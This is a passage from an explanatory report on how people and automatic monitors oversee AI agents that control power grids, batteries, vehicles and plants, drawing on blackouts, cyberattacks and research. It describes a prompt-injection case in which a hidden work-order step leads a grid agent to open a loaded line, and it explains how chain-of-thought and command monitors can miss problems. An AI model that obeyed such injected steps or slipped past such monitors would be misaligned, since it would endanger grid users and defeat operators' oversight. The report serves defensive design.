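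*d* also includes the agent's own computing time. Du and Chan treat a language model's response time as an ordinary feedback delay and a failed call as a lost message, which lets engineers reuse existing methods for unreliable networks. They expect a system that is stable under its fast controller to stay within bounds when a model supervises it, with wider bounds if the model makes larger errors or updates its instructions less often. They offer this as a design template and have not proved it.

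### Language models and deadlines

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested what happens when an agent has only seconds to plan. They simulated a local power line serving 40 prosumers, customers who both use and produce electricity, over 24 hours. When the line was likely to draw more than 1.1 MW, or its voltage came close to 95% of nominal, the agent asked some of the prosumers to use less. The language model, Llama-3.3-70B, never issued commands in kilowatts. It helped to choose a planning method and wrote the requests to customers, while ordinary code drew up the schedules and calculated the physical results.

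The agent could plan in one of four ways: fixing the whole plan at the start, revising it after each step, dividing the required reduction among branches of the line (hierarchical planning), or generating several complete schedules and testing each in a simulation (search). The researchers specified how long each method would take and set deadlines of 2, 4, 8 and 30 seconds.

When the language model chose a method on its own, it picked step-by-step revision in every run. The deadline test instead used a selector that combined the model's advice with scores that ordinary code calculated for each method, and this selector chose hierarchical planning. At the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, the agent delivered nine late plans in each simulated day. The researchers then added a deadline gate, a few lines of fixed code that replace any method too slow for the deadline, and no plan was late after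 that. At 2 seconds, the gate switched to step-by-step revision, and total planning time fell from 51 seconds to 13. At 4 seconds, it switched to a small search that compared two schedules and took under 3 seconds in total. At 8 and 30 seconds, it did not replace the chosen method.

The gate's choice was easy because the slow method, hierarchical planning, also performed poorly. On a score that penalises overload, low voltage and needless cuts (lower is better), the gated agent averaged about 1,485 at 2 seconds and 1,258 at 4 seconds. Hierarchical planning scored 2,388 in a separate comparison and was never the best method in any of 144 further scenarios. In those scenarios, a simple rule of using search if it fit the deadline and otherwise revising step by step did about as well as a trained selector that also took the deadlines into account. The results did not show a benefit from having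 a learned system decide how long to spend on a decision, at least for this simulated line.

The assigned costs left out the time a language model takes to answer, so de Curtò and de Zarzà measured it separately. They asked five models for 60 planning decisions each through a shared server. Llama's median response took 2.46 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 23.68 seconds. The 95th percentile was also above 4 seconds for two other models and below 4 seconds for the remaining two. These times include waiting on the server, so they reflect the speed of the service, not of the models alone.

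An operator who relies on the service will still experience those waits. If the battery agent made one such call for each of its 288 daily rounds, about 14 calls a day would take longer than 23 seconds. Those delays are harmless when setpoints change every five minutes, but they make the service useless for anything that has to happen within a few seconds.

A deadline gate also checks only the time. In another test, the researchers deliberately made the agent target the wrong customers and ask for too little. A check of whether the agent followed its declared planning method still found perfect agreement, even though the total voltage shortfall grew to 2.68 times its previous size. All of these results come from one simulated line with invented customers, and the researchers did not calibrate the delays to a real grid.

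### Attention as a queue

The time condition depends on the operator being free when the alarm arrives. Suppose a person must answer one question a month about each of the 20,000 batteries, such as whether to keep it running after an odd temperature reading, and each answer takes three minutes. That makes 1,000 hours of work a month. A month has about 730 hours, so if two operators are on duty at all times, each is busy roughly 68% of the time. If the questions arrive independently, the average wait is under three minutes.

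Now suppose that a storm or a faulty software update causes 5% of the batteries to send questions at once. At three minutes each, these thousand questions would take 50 operator-hours to answer. Two operators can answer 40 questions an hour, but about 27 ordinary questions still arrive every hour. That leaves time for 13 from the backlog, so clearing it would take more than three days. To clear it in 15 minutes, the company would need 200 operators.

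The monthly average doesn't predict a surge in requests, because it treats the batteries as independent, and a common cause makes them send requests at the same time. False alarms also add to the queue.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

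Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account, reporting that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Traffic signals were failing by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Around 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, almost two per car. Traffic and other factors caused some of these stops, but Waymo does not break down the total by cause. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the others.

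The network did not cause the delays during the outage. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that a message typically takes 150 milliseconds one way between a car and an assistant in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad. In February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Its staffing on the night of the outage is not public. Outsiders also cannot work out how much spare capacity such a team has, because all seven driverless-vehicle companies that answered a US senator's inquiry refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*).

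People trying to reach Waymo also had to wait. San Francisco's emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and at least one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's decision to suspend service depended on the electricity company's estimates for restoring power. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo suspended service after finding that those estimates had been too optimistic.

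Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it had few cars. The rule made cars wait for approval before each crossing, which is safe if one car requests approval at a quiet junction and an assistant answers in seconds. When hundreds of cars request approval for the same reason, the wait itself becomes a hazard. A quick answer can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

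Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. A person now makes one decision about the region instead of hundreds about single junctions. The battery company could do the same by grouping a thousand identical questions into one. Even if the operator spent half an hour on that one question, it would replace 50 hours of work. But a wrong answer would then apply to a thousand batteries, so the operator should probably try it on a few first.

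### Overseeing what is too fast to follow

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe how people can oversee a system that acts faster than they can, contrary to the common argument that such oversight is a fiction. For tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are "physically too slow to act", they give humans no routine part in the decision. But they combine this with other forms of oversight, including one in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the system must call for help. A single system can use several forms at once, so people can oversee different parts of it at different speeds.

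Limits that people set in advance can also slow the harm. Suppose the battery company programs every local controller to change its battery's power by no more than 0.5 kW per minute. The fleet can then change by at most 10 MW per minute, so a swing from full charging to full discharging takes at least 20 minutes. In the 6 minutes 41 seconds that the operator needs, the fleet's power changes by at most 67 MW instead of 200 MW. The operator still cannot follow individual commands, but can now stop most of the swing.

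The company gains that time by making the fleet respond more slowly. A fleet under this limit can't help much in the two seconds after a power station fails, unless the local controllers have a separate, fixed rule for responding to frequency. 67 MW may still be too much for the local grid, in which case the limit has to be tighter.

A harder objection is that people have to guess in advance what will go wrong. Spain and Portugal's defence plans were limits of this kind, and they protected against the wrong failure. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly expect AI to become unpredictable in situations unlike those it learned from. They want people to make the strategic decisions in such a crisis, but acknowledge that stress and overload make people's judgement worse. Operators who seldom intervene will also be out of practice. Sharma and Pursiainen argue from earlier research and do not test any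 of the four arrangements.

Still, the Iberian blackout supports the idea of slower oversight. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and people could have arranged that reserve long before 12:32. Spanish rules let the high-voltage grid run at up to 435 kV, and some generators had to stay connected only up to that same voltage, so anyone comparing the two limits could have seen that there was no margin between them.

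Power Magazine reports that the panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe, which should have served as a warning. Fast actions happen too quickly for a person to approve each one, but people can still be responsible for the limits. In Spain, people had months or years to correct those limits and did not do so in time.

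## What the operator and the agent cannot see

People can set sensible limits in advance, or step in during a crisis, only if they know what the equipment is doing. In the battery fleet, both the operator and the agent have incomplete and slightly outdated information. Engineers can calculate some of the missing values from the ones they have, and control theory provides a test for when this is possible.

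### When measurements reveal the state

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the system does next. A system is observable if someone who knows its past commands and measurements can work out that state. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, first defines an unobservable state as one that produces the same measurements as a state of zero, whatever commands the system receives. If the numbers represent errors, someone reading the measurements cannot tell an unobservable error from no error.

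Suppose the battery fleet consists of a northern and a southern group of 10,000 batteries each, and the company meters only their total power. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the errors of the two groups, meaning the number of megawatts by which each group's output exceeds its target. Each minute the northern error shrinks to a fraction *a* of its previous size, and the southern error to a fraction *b*. The meter shows only the sum, *y*, so the first two readings are

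*y*(0) = *x*₁ + *x*₂

*y*(1) = *a* · *x*₁ + *b* · *x*₂

The coefficients form the observability matrix, which has the rows (1, 1) and (*a*, *b*). Its rank is the number of rows that carry independent information. The system is observable if the rank equals the number of unknowns, which is two here.

If both groups behave alike, with *a* = *b* = 0.9, the second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank is 1. Suppose the north discharges 10 MW too much and the south 10 MW too little. The meter shows the sum of the two errors, which is 10 − 10 = 0 at the first reading, 9 − 9 = 0 at the second, and zero at every later one. Waiting doesn't help, because Dahleh and colleagues show that if something doesn't show up in as many readings as there are unknowns, it never will. Meanwhile, the surplus flows from north to south, and a power line between them carries 10 MW more than planned.

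If the southern error shrinks faster, with *b* = 0.5, the rank is 2. The same pair of errors, +10 and −10 MW, now produces a reading of zero followed by 9 − 5 = 4 MW. No other pair fits both readings, so the company can work out each group's error even though the meter measures only their sum.

In practice, the estimate can be poor even when the rank is 2. With *b* = 0.88 the rank is still 2, but the second reading is only 0.2 MW, and a 0.1 MW meter error in it changes the estimate for the northern group by 5 MW. With *b* = 0.5, the same error changes the estimate by 0.25 MW. A fleet of identical batteries running identical software is therefore close to the worst case for anyone who watches only the total. A second meter on the northern group solves the problem immediately, whatever *a* and *b* are. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, lists power systems and battery management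 among the fields that use this kind of analysis to choose what to measure.

The timing of readings can also hide an error. An oscillation becomes unobservable when its position is measured at intervals of exactly half its period. The battery agent reads its totals every five minutes, so a power swing that repeats every ten minutes could pass through zero at each reading and never appear in the agent's data.

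### Missing, old, false and ambiguous readings

The test assumes that every measurement is current and roughly correct. Measurements in real control rooms have four kinds of gap, which the table illustrates using one home battery as an example.

| Gap | What has happened | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | The garage is on fire, and nobody installed a smoke detector | Nothing |
| Old reading | The broadband line failed at 17:40 | 3 kW |
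| False reading | The sensor has drifted, and the battery delivers only 2 kW | 3 kW |
| Correct reading, unknown meaning | The battery is empty, or the householder has switched it off, or an intruder has | 0 kW |

The operator and the agent can use a time stamp to tell whether a reading is old, but not whether it is false. A second sensor can help them catch a false reading, but even if both sensors read 0 kW, those readings don't show why the battery stopped.

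Engineers measure how old a reading is by its age of information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define this as

Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*)

where *t* is the present time and *u*(*t*) is the time stamp on the freshest update received so far. The age grows by one second every second until a newer update arrives, and then falls to the time that update spent in transit. If a battery sends a reading every minute and each takes 20 seconds to arrive, the age climbs from 20 to 80 seconds and drops back again, with an average of 50.

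Sending readings more often doesn't always make them fresher. If the batteries send readings faster than the network can deliver them, the readings queue up and the operator keeps receiving old ones. Yates and colleagues explain that sending updates less often can then reduce the age of the readings. It also helps to let new readings overtake old ones, so a battery that reconnects after an hour should send its latest reading first and its backlog afterwards.

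How much harm an outdated reading does depends on the equipment. As the last reading gets older, the error in estimating the present state levels off in a stable system but grows exponentially in an unstable one. If an office thermometer fails, the room's temperature will still be between the outdoor temperature and the heating's maximum. In a runaway reactor, an uncertainty of 0.5 °C that doubles every minute becomes 16 °C after five minutes. A home battery is an intermediate case. After an hour without a reading, its stored energy may have risen or fallen by up to 5 kWh, and the uncertainty keeps growing until it covers the whole range from empty to full.

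An old reading can mislead an operator or agent if nothing shows that it is old. From 9 to 11 January 2019, the frequency of the continental European grid averaged about 0.03 Hz too low. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) traces this to frozen measurements on four power lines between Germany and Austria, which gave false input to the automatic controller that balances generation with demand. The deviation was small, but it overlapped with the normal evening swing in frequency, when power stations change their schedules, and so left less room for any further fault. According to ENTSO-E, grid operators have since started checking for frozen measurements and comparing data sources. A check for frozen measurements can look for values that never fluctuate, but it needs an exception for a battery whose reading correctly stays at zero.

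### Filling gaps from a model

Grid operators cannot measure every line, so they use state estimation, which combines the available measurements with a mathematical model of the network. At a junction of three lines, for example, meters might show 60 MW arriving on the first and 25 MW leaving on the second. The third line has no meter, but it must be carrying away the other 35 MW. An estimator does this for thousands of lines at once, and where it has more measurements than it needs, it can also detect contradictions between them. Operators then use the result for contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of a line or power station to check whether anything else would overload.

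The model has to specify which lines are in service. If the third line in the example has disconnected but the model still includes it, the estimator will either report 35 MW on that line or, if other meters contradict this, find no solution.

The battery company would be tempted to fill gaps in its data by assuming that the batteries followed its commands, which is riskier. Suppose the agent orders all 20,000 batteries to discharge at 3 kW. The log shows 60 MW of commands sent, but 400 batteries are offline and another 980 are empty, and the local controllers on the empty ones reject the command. The remaining 18,620 deliver about 55.9 MW. The offline batteries could be adding or absorbing up to 2 MW, so the true total is between 53.9 and 57.9 MW.

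A log entry shows only that a message left the supervisory system, not that it arrived, that the local controller accepted it, or that the inverter changed its output. Even a confirmation from the local controller shows only that it accepted the command. If an estimator assumes that commands were carried out wherever it has no reading, it will hide any failures there. The observability test has the same weakness, because it subtracts the known effect of past commands before checking for errors, and that effect is known only if the devices carried out the commands.

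### The alarm that failed silently

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada. State estimation failed that afternoon at MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability for the region. At 12:15 its estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large error because its model still showed a line in service that was out. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, an analyst investigating the error switched off the estimator's automatic runs, which took place every five minutes. The analyst corrected the line's status but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

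Staff noticed the problem at about 14:40, but by then a second line had disconnected, and the model did not reflect that change either. When an engineer asked about that line at 15:09, the operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. Twenty minutes later, they established by telephone that it was out. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to cascade.

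The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the Ohio company whose lines were failing, stalled after delivering its last valid alarm at 14:14. The rest of the control system still collected correct readings and could send commands. Operators rely on alarms to direct their attention because nobody can watch thousands of values at once. FirstEnergy had no alarm to report a failure of the alarm system, so its operators took the silence to mean that nothing had changed.

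At 14:41 the main server failed. The backup server took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the computer support staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the support staff restarted the main server, confirmed that every expected program was running, and believed they had fixed the fault. The alarms were still frozen, and the support staff did not ask the operators whether any were arriving. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, and their pens drew the last valid value as a flat line.

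High-voltage lines had begun to disconnect at about 15:05 as they touched overgrown trees. Neighbouring organisations telephoned with warnings, but the operators trusted their own outdated view of the grid and discounted the calls. By 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout, and even that might have been too late. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that the operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarm system, and that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO of such a loss.

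In Texas, a procedure that ERCOT (2026) put into effect on 1 May now requires its staff to report any complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts 30 continuous minutes at a staffed control centre. They have until 24 hours after they recognise the event or the end of the next business day, whichever is later. A partial loss also counts as an event for later analysis if it impairs real-time decisions for 30 minutes. Examples include lost contact with remote equipment and unacceptable results from a state estimator. These rules help the industry learn from failures, but they would not have helped FirstEnergy's operators that afternoon, because the deadline runs from when somebody recognises the loss and nobody did so for more than 90 minutes.

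### Thirty power sites that went quiet

Operators can also know that they have lost contact without knowing what the loss means. On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes attacks on the remote terminal units, the devices through which a distribution company monitors and controls a site. The attackers installed corrupted software on most of these units, which made the units restart endlessly. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms continued to generate electricity.

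From a distant control room, a working farm with a broken terminal unit looks the same as one that has stopped. The sites had backup communication links, but these don't help when the device they connect to is broken. In two cases the attackers also disabled relays that detect and isolate electrical faults, so continued generation did not prove that a site was safe. CERT Polska concluded that even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. The battery company could not assume the same of its own fleet, whose power can swing by 200 MW.

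On the same morning, the attackers stopped a steam turbine at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Staff saw that the turbine had stopped, but contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the intruders entered through a wind farm's router and crossed the distribution company's private mobile network, which let any connected device reach any other.

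Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30, but the attackers remained in its network until about 10:10. Restoring the controllers to factory settings shortened the outage but erased their logs, and the investigation took more than three months. An overseer who resets a misbehaving agent or device must likewise choose between recovering quickly and preserving evidence of what went wrong, unless the logs are also stored elsewhere.

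### Six numbers and a reboot

Researchers are now training agents to interpret this kind of ambiguity by themselves. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, built a software replica of a small plant with two water tanks, the two controllers that run them, and three computers from which staff supervise the process. An intruder tries to break into one of the computers and use it to tamper with a tank. The defending agent cannot see the tanks or the state of any computer. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of data packets, one for traffic between the parts of the network and one for each computer and controller.

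The agent uses these counts to decide whether to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset locks the intruder out by restarting the target and changing its password and network address, but it can interrupt a process that was running normally. The counts are accurate, but they also include ordinary traffic, such as an engineer adjusting a controller, so the agent has to guess what they mean.

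Le and Stadler treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions without seeing the state directly. The most successful version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the whole plant, each a full description of how far the intruder has got and whether each tank is healthy. It updates the guesses every period. If 150 of the 500 include a corrupted tank, the agent puts the probability of corruption at 30%.

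Le and Stadler assign a penalty of 10 to each period in which a tank is corrupted and a penalty of 3 to resetting it. Counting a single period, resetting is the better choice once the probability of corruption exceeds 30%, and at exactly that level seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process. The trained agent also takes later periods into account, so its threshold may be different, but the example shows how much the decision to reset depends on two penalties that somebody chose in advance.

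In tests against three types of attacker, this agent did almost as well as one that could see the whole state. That is impressive for an agent working from six packet counts. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender would not have.

Le and Stadler also simplified the link between traffic and state. Learning how the counts vary with every combination of plant state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or some 95 years of recording. They recorded 40,000 periods over 14 days and assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. Under this assumption, a tank that the attacker corrupted an hour ago and then left alone produces the same traffic as a healthy one. They did not test the agent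 on other plants or attacks, and they leave operational safety (which resets would endanger the process itself) for future work.

### Two partial views

An operator at such a plant would see nearly the opposite of what the agent sees. The operator's screen shows the water level but probably not the packet counts. If the agent resets a tank that looks normal, the operator cannot tell whether it has caught an intruder or mistaken a busy afternoon of maintenance for one. Pogorelec suggests showing staff the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine. A company could build this display without a learning agent. It would let the operator see the agent's estimates, but it would rest on the same assumptions the agent uses.

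In the battery fleet, the agent has district totals, prices and forecasts. The operator has alarms, the last reading from each battery, and calls from householders. An operator who approves the agent's plan based on the agent's own summary adds no new information. An automatic check on proposed commands is likewise only as reliable as the readings it uses. The difference in what the agent and operator know can also affect whether the agent lets the operator stop it, which researchers study as the partially observable off-switch game.

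Agreement between the operator's view and the agent's view is reassuring only if the two come from different sources. If the operator's screen and the agent's input both come from the same cloud service, a frozen value in that service will mislead both, and their readings will still match. The company should therefore record the source of each reading for every important quantity.

### Better readings and narrower authority

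An independent sensor has to survive the fault and also measure something useful. A few of FirstEnergy's charts received their signal directly instead of through the failed servers. They worked all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which revealed little about the failing lines. For the battery company, a good candidate is a meter on each district's connection to the grid, with its own communication link and records that the agent cannot alter. If the company divides the fleet into 40 districts of 500 batteries, opposite errors can still cancel within a district, but each district has at most 2.5 MW of batteries.

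Because such a meter measures effects, the operator can also use it to check whether devices follow commands. The operator could command the 500 batteries in one district to cut their output by 1 kW each for a minute and check that the meter shows a change of about 0.5 MW. If it shows 0.3 MW, roughly 200 batteries have not responded, regardless of what the log records. The change has to be large enough to stand out from the normal variation in household demand. The test would not reveal the equal and opposite errors of the northern and southern groups, because if both groups follow the command, the total changes only by the expected amount.

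Time stamps are easy to add, but they show a reading's true age only if the sensor applies them when it takes the measurement. If the supervisory system stamps each reading on arrival, a reading that spent ten minutes in a queue looks new. Screens should show the age beside each value and mark values that come from a model instead of a sensor. Time stamps are not enough for alarms, because long silences are normal for them. A test alarm sent every minute from a field device all the way to the operator's screen would have exposed FirstEnergy's alarm failure within minutes, and would have shown the support staff that their restart had not worked.

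The company can also reduce what the agent may do as its readings get older. Suppose a power line had 10 MW of spare capacity at the last reading, and other customers can use up at most 1 MW of it per minute. If the reading is Δ minutes old, the agent can safely add at most 10 − Δ MW. After four minutes it may add 6 MW, and after ten minutes it may add nothing. The permitted change has to shrink much faster for an unstable process, such as the overheating reactor, but can level off for a stable one because the uncertainty levels off too.

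Under this rule, a network failure would take away the agent's authority even while it was correcting a problem, such as an overloaded line, so the rule should probably restrict commands that add to the load more than commands that reduce it. The rule also doesn't protect against false readings. If a faulty sensor sends a wrong value every second, the age of the latest reading stays close to zero and the agent keeps its full authority.

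## Automatic checks between the agent and the equipment

The battery company can decide that its agent may add only 6 MW to a power line when the last reading is four minutes old, but software has to apply that rule because no operator can apply it to 5.76 million setpoints a day. A monitor is an automatic check on an agent's commands, reasoning or physical effects. It should run separately from the agent, because otherwise one software fault or intruder could disable both. CISA and its partner agencies suggest using safety thresholds and alternative sensor readings to decide when a person must step in.

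### Commands, effects and reasoning

A command monitor checks an instruction before it reaches the equipment. A basic monitor checks format and range, so it blocks a 50 kW setpoint for a 5 kW battery. A more advanced one calculates what the command would do to the grid. Either can prevent harm completely, because the equipment has not yet acted, but only the kinds of harm that its rules or model cover. For example, a monitor that doesn't account for flooding would allow a 3 kW setpoint for the same battery in a flooded garage.

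An effect monitor compares measurements with what the equipment should be doing. For example, an alarm might trigger when the fleet's output differs from its schedule by 10 MW for two minutes. It works whatever the cause, so it can catch a broken inverter or an intruder who bypasses the agent, as well as the agent's own mistakes. But it triggers only after the physical change has begun, and it misses whatever the sensors miss, such as equal and opposite errors in two groups of batteries. It also misses slow damage, because the power readings look normal every day even if the agent works the batteries so hard that they wear out in four years instead of ten.

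A reasoning monitor reads the text a language model writes while it works out what to do. If the battery agent writes that it will ignore the approved schedule because the price is high, the monitor can hold the command before it reaches the equipment. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

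A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has nothing to check when a learned controller, like the one at Yokkaichi, turns sensor readings directly into valve positions. An agent that reasons soundly from a sensor reading that has stopped updating writes nothing suspicious, and a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its decision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models and finds that many of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

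A company can cover some of these gaps by using more than one kind of monitor. If a meter's reading freezes, a command monitor can miss the problem and the agent's reasoning can look sound, but a separate meter on the district's grid connection would still show the effect.

### A fallback that can still recover

Blocking an agent's command can leave equipment in an unsafe state, such as a valve left open while a tank fills. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001, deals with this by pairing an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback controller. The untrusted controller runs the equipment only while the fallback could still bring it back to safety.

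*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A simple test then checks whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

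With physical equipment, it is often impossible to check whether a command is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore makes an easier check, whether the fallback could still recover the equipment after the command. It rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows all others. The untrusted part of the system can also be a person. After major surgery, for example, a patient may press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

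The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses the much simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

A tank shows how to find the switching point. Suppose an agent controls the inlet valve of a tank whose water must never rise above 10 m. The level rises by up to 0.2 m per minute, a monitor reads it once a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to close. In the worst case, the level reaches the switching point just after a reading. It then rises by 0.2 m before the next reading and by up to 0.4 m while the valve closes. The monitor must therefore take over at

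10 − 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 9.4 m

At a reading of 9.39 m, the agent stays in control. When the next reading is 9.59 m, the monitor closes the valve, and the water stops rising at or below 9.99 m. With a switching point of 9.8 m, the water could reach 10.39 m in the same sequence.

The level at which the monitor takes over depends on what the agent requests. If the agent requests filling at 0.1 m per minute and cannot change that before the next check, it can stay in control up to 9.7 m. A monitor with one fixed level must be set for the fastest filling rate, so it takes over earlier than necessary when filling is slower.

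Sha lists conditions that engineers must verify before they rely on such a design. Faults in the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the fallback, the fallback must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. For the tank, this means the level sensor, the monitor and the valve should not depend on the cloud service where the agent runs.

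The equipment must also behave as the engineers assumed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change how the equipment responds and make the original design fail. If the tank's valve sticks and takes four minutes to close, the level can reach 10.39 m after a reading of 9.39 m, even though the monitor worked as designed. Their extended version, RSimplex, includes a monitor for this kind of uncertainty and a fallback designed to tolerate it.

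In the battery illustration, Simplex works well inside one garage, where the local controller can stop a battery from running empty on its own. Protecting a power line is harder because recovery depends on thousands of garages receiving a new command in time. With 400 batteries offline, the monitor must allow for up to 2 MW of battery power not responding, so it must take control from the agent earlier.

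### Google's eight safeguards

Google combined several kinds of check in its data centre cooling systems. In 2016 it introduced software that recommended actions for operators to carry out by hand, but operators found this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, by August 2018, an AI system in the cloud controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the data centre.

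Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, two of which applied before an action. The AI system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. The cloud software then checked the remaining choice against constraints that the operators had defined, and the control system on site checked it again against its own constraints. Two more safeguards worked while the system ran: continuous monitoring for violations of the constraints and constant communication between the cloud and the site.

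The other four covered how control was taken away from the AI. The system switched automatically to a neutral state if it violated a constraint, made the transfer smoothly to avoid sudden changes, and kept the site's ordinary rules ready as a backup. Operators could also override the AI at any time.

Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the possible savings. Even so, cooling efficiency improved from 12% better than the historical level at launch to about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not report how often any safeguard was triggered, so the savings are much better documented than the safety. The confidence estimate is probably the weakest of the eight safeguards, because the agent produces it and can be wrong even when its estimate is high. The on-site check is stronger because it does not depend on the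 cloud software being correct.

Later systems, including the 2022 building trials and the chemical plants where agents move valves, have kept much of this structure, with conventional controls or safety functions behind the agent. Researchers have also begun to add a calculation of what each command would do in current conditions, which a fixed list of limits cannot provide.

### Testing a command on a simulated grid

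In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built such a monitor for agents that operate power grids. One danger it addresses is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. For example, an attacker might add a step to a work order that has the agent open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command is correctly written and the agent has permission to send it, but it could overload other lines or cut off part of the grid.

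The agent has no credentials for the equipment. It can only propose one of four actions: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some demand, or do nothing. TwinGridShield first checks that the proposal is well formed. It then applies the proposal to a simulated copy of the grid and calculates the resulting power flows. If *x* is the present state, *a* the proposed action, *f* the simulation and *S* the set of states within all the limits, the monitor releases the action only if

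*a* is well formed and *f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*

The limits require the grid to stay connected, every line and generator to stay within its rating, and any cut in demand to stay within a budget, with a separate budget for critical customers. If the proposal violates any limit, the monitor blocks it and sends a list of the violated limits to a person or a certified controller. The monitor also records every decision in a log. Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one.

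Rafy proves that no released action can take the grid outside *S* if every command passes through the monitor, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the simulation predicts exactly the quantities the limits refer to. The last condition is the hard one to meet in practice.

The test used a standard miniature grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. A random action generator, not a language model, stood in for the agent and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 simulated attacks. A format check released all 421, and a filter that searched for suspicious phrases released 210. TwinGridShield released none, and let through every safe action in another 500 trials without an attack. It made 95% of its decisions in less than half a millisecond, although a real grid would take longer to simulate.

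The zero is weak evidence about real grids because the same simulation decided which actions counted as unsafe and which ones to block. As Rafy acknowledges, the test shows only that the program follows its own rules. In a more informative second experiment, Rafy left the monitor's model unchanged but judged the results on a grid that differed from it. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the monitor wrongly released.

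| Difference between model and grid | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each point is higher or lower than measured, by up to | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every line's true rating is lower than in the model, by | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand do less damage because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, while the errors in the ratings all go in the same direction. If engineers suspect that the ratings are up to 20% too high, they can set the monitor to check against 80% of each rating, but it will block some safe commands whenever the ratings are right. Rafy leaves that trade-off to the grid's operators.

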